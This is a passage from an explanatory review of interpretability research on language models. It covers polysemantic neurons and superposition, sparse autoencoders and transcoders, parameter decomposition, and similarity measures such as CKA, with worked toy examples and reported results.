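Early work suggested that single neurons could represent concepts. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a neuron that responded to human faces. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found one that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Holding this neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a neuron that responded to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider".

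Other neurons responded to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, most neurons seemed to be polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

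Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. That view of neurons was still widely accepted in 2025, when *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* described individual neurons as inherently entangled. Researchers usually attributed this entanglement to superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

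Suppose a network has to store three features but has only two dimensions. It can give them directions 120° apart in the plane:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each feature vector vᵢ has length one, and the dot product of any two, such as v₁·v₂, is −½. The network stores a set of active features by adding their vectors to get a total h. It reads feature i by computing vᵢ·h and replacing negative results with zero, as ReLU does.

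| Active features | h | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two give false readings of −½, which the threshold removes. When two are active, they interfere with each other, so each reads only ½, and the threshold can't correct this. When all three are active, they cancel and every reading is zero.

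The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs and two or more on 0.03%. Features would then interfere on only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any. If each were active half the time, they would interfere on more than half of those inputs. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

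If the two coordinates of h were neurons, both would look polysemantic, because the first is non-zero for all three features and the second for two of them. So superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. In the toy network with hidden activations a + b and a − b, each neuron responds to both inputs, yet the two features lie along perpendicular directions and don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same point about rotated features, and adds that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

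### The evidence for neurons

Arora and colleagues argued in January 2026 that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. Researchers had often compared learned dictionaries with the entries of an MLP layer's output. Each entry is a sum over all the layer's neurons, so it is no more special than an entry of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves.

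They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top k and set all the others to their average activation. If s is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, the measure of success is

faithfulness = (s with only the top k intact − s with all averaged) / (normal s − s with all averaged)

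A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the model's normal preference. Circuits built from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

This shows that few neurons matter for the choice, but each of them could still be unintelligible. A second experiment tested the neurons' meaning more directly, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 important neurons for this question, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions they tried, rescaling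 a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the answer from the capital to the state. These results are impressive for individual neurons, but the other 234 were left out of the groups, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 makes a much broader claim. In most recent language models, a neuron computes a product of two weighted sums:

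activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive. The first factor is a gate, and the second can have either sign. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each sign, or "pole", may have its own job. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

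Cammarata also offers a different account of neurons that seem to mix concepts, in which a neuron takes on new inputs during training by extending what it already does. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the end result, the mixture would look arbitrary.

The two accounts predict different results when a network has too few neurons. If superposition is the cause, a neuron should acquire unrelated features that seldom occur together. On Cammarata's account, it should cover a coarser category, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were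 easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original simply had too few neurons. But Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and the ratings of neurons as "easily interpretable" rest on a researcher's judgement rather than a blind test.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, reports more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

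They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the components that drove the neuron and the components that used its output. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. Language-model agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** a model with the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
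- **Simulation:** activations predicted from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.
- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy alternative because it is seldom on the neuron's topic, so the 95% probably overstates how good the descriptions are. The synthesis test is more convincing, because a description that only summarised accidental similarities among the top examples would be a poor guide to writing text that activates the neuron more strongly. But the test can't show that the description covers everything that activates the neuron.

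### A neuron that writes "John"

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by their outputs as well as by the inputs that activate them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of its activations doesn't mention the name.

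Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates them into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. So even if single neurons represent concepts such as a name well, it may take a group of neurons to represent a fact.

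Other researchers at Anthropic describe neurons quite differently. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation in a way that depends on context. Both descriptions could fit the John neuron, which helps recall both a piece of software and an evangelist but does the same thing each time.

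### How many neurons does a prediction need?

The 92.2% figure came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether it holds more widely. For 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, they measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

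| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Whether this counts against neurons depends on the goal. For someone who wants to know what a particular neuron represents, it doesn't matter if a larger model uses more neurons. But explaining everything behind a prediction means accounting for hundreds of thousands of them, however clear each one is. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they explained a narrow contrast between two verb forms and ignored everything common to both.

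The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure left out the neurons in the model's one "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. When inneratom-ai included those neurons, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%, though 12% was enough to stay within the same loss if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

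*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a reason why neurons might be fairly clean even if superposition is real. Linsefors thinks the compression happens in the residual stream, where space is tightest, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the extra superposition saved. Splitting a network's weights into parts also gave fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, and we would expect more parts than neurons if those layers used superposition.

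On this view, the plane with three features corresponds to the residual stream, and the thresholds belong to the neurons that read from it. Each neuron picks out one direction, suppresses the small false readings and passes on a cleaner signal. Turner and colleagues also locate interference in the narrow residual stream, so the disagreement is mainly about the neurons.

One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which suggested that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's performance advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage vanished without the mixing. This removes one piece of evidence for superposition among neurons, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent from trained language models.

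### Weak activations and the meaning of "one concept"

Estimates of how many neurons respond to a single topic depend heavily on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every 10,000 tokens its activation is 10 on 1 token about the Titanic, 3 on 20 tokens about other voyages and 1 on 100 tokens about steam engines. If we ignore activations below half the maximum, the neuron responds only to the Titanic. If we ignore those below a quarter, it responds to two topics, and if we count everything, it responds to three. The Titanic accounts for less than 1% of the tokens on which the neuron is active and about 6% of its total activation (10 of 170 units).

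A neuron's effect on the output need not be proportional to its activation. Tigges and colleagues report that most of the effect comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which supports giving strong activations more weight. The 2.9% result is less relevant than it seems because the pruning ranks neurons against one another on each token, so an activation that is weak for its neuron could still be among the strongest on that token and be kept. A small average rise in loss could also hide large errors on a few unusual tokens.

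Even with a fixed threshold, researchers have to decide which activations belong together. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that fires for "bank" meaning both a lender and a riverside. Standard measures count this as two concepts in one neuron, but the neuron may simply detect the word. In models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, active neurons overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Some reported polysemanticity therefore arises because researchers group activations by meaning while the network groups them by spelling. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, where 18% to 36% of features mixed senses of a word.

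But a sufficiently inventive reader can find a common theme in almost anything. Growth from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes historical sense, but a later layer still can't distinguish the two from the neuron's output alone. As a compromise for such cases, *DUNE* (2026) groups the inputs that activate a neuron by how they activate it, then splits the neuron's incoming weights into subunits that add up to the original.

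The choice of texts also matters, because a description that holds up on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) proposed tests on all three in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replying to Goodfire that explanations are most valuable where a model does something unexpected.

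Comparing neurons with other methods on practical tasks avoids some of the argument over what counts as one concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, top examples and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

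## Learned dictionaries of features

Under superposition, a network's feature directions can't all align with neurons, and nobody knows them in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to learn these directions from unlabeled activations. It reconstructs a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

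### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The encoder of an SAE turns the activations h into a longer list f, with one number for each dictionary entry. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of h:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and the matching number in f sets how much of that direction to add. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied dictionaries for it with between 768 and 98,304 entries. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss

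L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct the activations by using hundreds of entries at once, none of which would have to be meaningful.

Early SAEs penalised the sum of the numbers in f. This penalty also shrinks the numbers that should be large, which makes the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs avoid the problem by keeping only the k largest numbers. JumpReLU SAEs set every number below a learned threshold to zero and penalise how many remain.

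An SAE can have one entry along the direction of each of the three features that lie 120° apart in a plane. If its encoder uses the same directions, the SAE reconstructs any single active feature exactly. When two features are active together, their interference makes the reconstruction only half as long as h.

### Labels and scores

Researchers use language models to write descriptions of entries, as they do for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used two tests of these descriptions that need little computation. In "detection", a model reads the description and judges which passages activate the entry. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the entry.

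Average interpretability scores can be misleading. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a hypothetical dictionary in which most entries each detect one pair of words and the few others do all the reconstruction. Almost every entry would score well, even if the few that did the reconstruction were unintelligible. They recommend weighting each entry's score by how often the entry is active.

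### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not the computation that produces them. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it takes the input to an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output. Researchers can therefore use its entries in place of the layer's neurons and trace a path through them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose entries read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The approximate output of layer l is

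ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to l

where a(k) lists the activations of the entries that read from layer k. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They had left out the easiest predictions, but this is still a large loss.

To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as fixed corrections. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of an earlier entry s on a later entry t becomes

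effect = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the linear paths from s to t. The effects on an entry add up to its input before the threshold. An attribution graph shows the entries, tokens, errors and outputs as nodes, and these effects as arrows between them. Removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks the graph to about a tenth of its size and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

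In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to entries that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to entries that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which can't be explained with this method because it freezes attention.

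The corrections guarantee an exact match with the original output, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturbed the original model along the directions of particular entries and checked whether other entries and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

### How the penalty shapes the entries

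An SAE can find units that a network doesn't use. In the toy network, which outputs a and ignores b, the four hidden states are (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0). One possible dictionary has entries for the values of a and b, along (1, 1), (1, −1) and their opposites. Another has one entry for each whole state. Both reconstruct every state perfectly, but they differ in cost when every direction has length one:

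| Dictionary | Active entries per input | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Values of a and b | 2 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Whole hidden states | 1 | 2 |

Either kind of penalty selects the dictionary of whole states. Its entries would be easy to label, as "both inputs are +1", "only a is +1" and so on, but none of them corresponds to a alone, which is the only input the network uses.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape using two entries. A larger dictionary can instead have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time.

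Broad entries also tend to split as a dictionary grows, for example from "math" into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that this splitting is not robust. If the direction for "algebra" already includes what all mathematics has in common, the "math" entry can stay inactive on algebra, so one fewer entry is active. They call this absorption. Anyone using the "math" entry to detect mathematics would miss algebra without warning.

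Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a unique and complete set that cannot be broken down further. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

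Other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to break such entries into parts. It split the entry for Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with "E". A language model given only descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

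These experiments are good evidence that a dictionary's size partly determines its units, but weaker evidence about which units the network uses. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions and had its own sparsity constraint, so the parts it found need not be more basic to the network than "Einstein".

There may be no single dictionary to find. The interpretability researcher Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about particular animals, while others respond to size, whether of animals, houses or economies. The activations are then a sum over animals and also a sum over attributes:

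h = Σ cᵢfᵢ = Σ c′ⱼf′ⱼ

Adding both sums gives 2h, so no dictionary can contain both sets of units with the values that the circuits use. One critic objected that only the attributes are real units, because the model has no way to represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that a circuit for facts about elephants would look hopelessly complicated if described by attributes. If being a vehicle depends partly on how the network uses something, Bushnaq has the stronger argument, although the example shows only that a network could work this way.

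### Interpretable entries from random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and test them. The fuzzing scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, especially with larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

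The likely reason is that random layers preserve information about which word is present, as probes on ELMo's random layer also suggested. Entries from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. SAEs therefore pick up something that training added, but an average interpretability score doesn't measure it.

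A dictionary can also reconstruct its data well while missing most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result means that good reconstruction, a common reason for trusting a dictionary, is not enough on its own.

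### What reconstructions leave out

Papers often report how much of a model's performance survives when reconstructions replace its activations. The usual measure is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" means the model's prediction error after someone sets the activations to zero. By this measure, Leask and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 Small recovered between 91.5% and 98.0%.

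These numbers overstate the quality of the reconstructions because they use zeroing a layer of the residual stream as the baseline, which nearly destroys the model. If the original loss is 2, and zeroing raises it to 13 while the reconstructions raise it to 3, the loss recovered is 10/11, or 91%, even though a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe drop in ability. Bushnaq prefers to estimate how much training compute would produce a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE. The best figure Bushnaq knew of was about 10% of the original compute, for a 16-million-entry SAE at one layer of GPT-4. Such estimates are rough, but they give a better sense of how much the reconstructions miss.

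### Dictionaries compared with plain probes

If dictionary entries were the concepts a model uses, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 entries whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

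For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on new examples. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test examples were of a different kind from the training data.

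Smith and colleagues tried detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards). A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC above 0.99 on the new prompts. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. About 20 entries together could, but they transferred less well than the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

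Some relevant information was missing from the reconstructions themselves. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstructions did almost as well as one trained on the original activations, but on new prompts its AUROC was 0.048 lower. After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that transfer better. The objection is fair, because people defined "harmful intent" when they labelled the prompts, and the model may have no unit that matches it. The comparisons are strong evidence against SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence against the claim that their entries are units of the network.

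### Answers from the defenders

Unlike plain probes, SAEs don't need labels, so they can reveal something that nobody was looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed an SAE entry that responded to question marks. This led them to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected the flaw before training any probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's success. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

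Marks thinks SAEs are most promising where no labelled data can isolate an unwanted concept. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that used gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They switched off the SAE features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, which reduced the bias without gender labels. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words later turned out to work too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

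In the same discussion, one of the DeepMind researchers said that SAEs, like clustering algorithms, can suggest hypotheses but don't discover a model's "true" directions. Marks largely agreed, so the disagreement is now more about how useful the entries can be than about what they are.

Some evidence suggests that entries are more than arbitrary clusters. Saurez and colleagues report that SAEs trained without class labels find entries aligned with the directions of class names, such as "France". Ablating an entry can also show whether it affects the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small's activations during the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues also used. Some entries responded strongly to particular names. Ablating these reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.7 logits. The model normally prefers the right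 answer by about 3.7 logits.

Even after Munigety removed fifteen such entries at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, so the entries contribute to the answer but the model doesn't depend on them. More selective entries tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). When Munigety changed the prompts, the entries largely kept their firing patterns, but ablating them had much less effect, which a label based on firing alone wouldn't reveal.

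Better designs may fix some of the known faults. Smith and colleagues point to Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so a general entry is less likely to stop firing on cases that a more specific one covers. This seems to have reduced absorption considerably. Kantamneni and Engels also say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that future SAEs may prove useful even if current ones don't stand out. But the problems are still open, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists splitting, absorption and entries that change with the random seed among the failures of SAEs.

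### Decomposing the weights

Goodfire argues that activations reveal a great deal about the structure of the data and much less about the computation, and that researchers should look for a network's units in its weights. The method is called parameter decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into many simple parts, so that

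Wx ≈ Σ u_c (v_c·x)

Each part takes the component of the input x along one direction, v_c, and outputs that amount along another, u_c. A separate network estimates how necessary each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates as far as possible while keeping the model's output the same when unnecessary parts are weakened or removed.

The output must stay the same when any combination of unnecessary parts is removed. Otherwise the method could create a special part for every input and ignore the rest. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and others that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

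In the toy network, one way to split the first layer's weights is

h = (1, 1)·a + (1, −1)·b

The output adds half of each hidden activation, so the first part contributes (½ + ½)a = a and the second contributes (½ − ½)b = 0. The part that reads b is unnecessary on every input, so only the part that reads a remains. An SAE trained on the same hidden layer would learn the four whole states instead, because its loss doesn't depend on what the output unit does with them.

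Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. When they allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of active transcoder entries grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This is strong evidence that the method avoids splitting, at least in a small model. When weak activity was ignored, a language model also rated the parts about as coherent as ordinary transcoder entries. Many parts in the attention layers spanned several heads, including a pair that directed attention to recent tokens.

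The decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary parts switched on, the model performed like one trained with 8% to 12% of the original compute. When the optimiser searched for a damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary parts, the divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their input, much as Cammarata describes for neurons.

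Weights don't vary with the input, so the parts could hold only standing knowledge. Even if the decomposition succeeded, the model's representations of its current input would still be in the activations, as the amounts v_c·x along the directions that the parts read. But the method identifies these representations by what the network's computation reads and writes instead of by how compactly they describe the activations. In Bushnaq's example, it could find both animals and attributes because it doesn't require all circuits to share one dictionary.

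## Curves, circles and similarity structure

Two networks trained on the same task from different starting weights generally have no matching neurons or directions, so a researcher can't compare their activations number by number. But both networks may treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, tests for this. In RSA, the arrangement of a whole set of activations is what might carry the information.

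### Comparing tables of distances

To compare two systems, a researcher gives both the same stimuli and records their activations. The researcher makes a table for each system of the distances between the activations for every pair of stimuli, then correlates the entries of the two tables. The tables are the same size even if one system is a brain and the other is a network with 4,000 neurons.

In the toy network, with inputs a and b and hidden activations (a + b, a − b), the squared distances are:

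| Pair of inputs | Distance in the input | Distance in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Differ in a only | 4 | 8 |
| Differ in b only | 4 | 8 |
| Differ in both | 8 | 16 |

The second column of distances is exactly twice the first, so the correlation is 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let X have one row of activations per stimulus, with each neuron's average subtracted, and let Y be the same for the other system. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the dot products for every pair of stimuli, and

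CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all entries. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that centres the tables instead of the activations. The result is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Rotating the activations changes neither measure. If Q is a rotation, then QQᵀ is the identity and

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Rotating the activations leaves every distance between them the same, so it doesn't change the CKA score. Multiplying them all by one number doesn't change the score either, but stretching them along a single direction does. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that such a measure is appealing because neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA as a way to compare networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). According to *Similarity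 and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), they found that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where several earlier measures failed.

A high score shows that two systems arrange these stimuli alike, but not that either system uses the arrangement. Suppose a second toy network has the same hidden layer but output weights of (½, −½), so that it outputs b regardless of a. The two hidden layers have a CKA of 1, even though the first network outputs a regardless of b.

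### Features that take up little variance

These measures also give most weight to whatever makes the activations vary most. For example, a layer might store two independent, balanced features, one as ±3 on one neuron and the other as ±1 on a second neuron. Later neurons can read both perfectly, but the first feature accounts for 90% of the variance. The layer's CKA is 9/√82, or about 0.99, with a network that stores only the first feature, and 1/√82, or about 0.11, with a network that stores only the second.

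Trained networks can also represent one feature with much more variance than another. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks output both perfectly on new examples. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one.

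The hard feature mattered just as much to the output. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the difference of means for either feature, they reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a much smaller push.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though it did not close it. A network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The bias is not universal, as ResNets, a family of image networks, favoured shape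 over colour in one experiment even though shape was harder to learn.

The bias can mislead comparisons between systems. In RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. This is a serious problem for studies that compare language models with brains, because a good match may reflect only the simplest features that both systems represent.

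Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers often choose what to intervene on with methods that favor high-variance features, so they can still miss others. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme possibility. A system that worked this way would use information that no simple analysis of its states could find.

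### Days of the week on a circle

Similarity structure within a single model can also suggest what carries the information. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder entries that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructed activations, and the months did the same in another's.

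A feature is irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because knowing one may tell us nothing about the other. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, since their squares always add to the same number.

If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day k lies at the angle 2πk/7:

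(x, y) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Adding m days is a rotation by θ = 2πm/7:

new x = x cos θ − y sin θ

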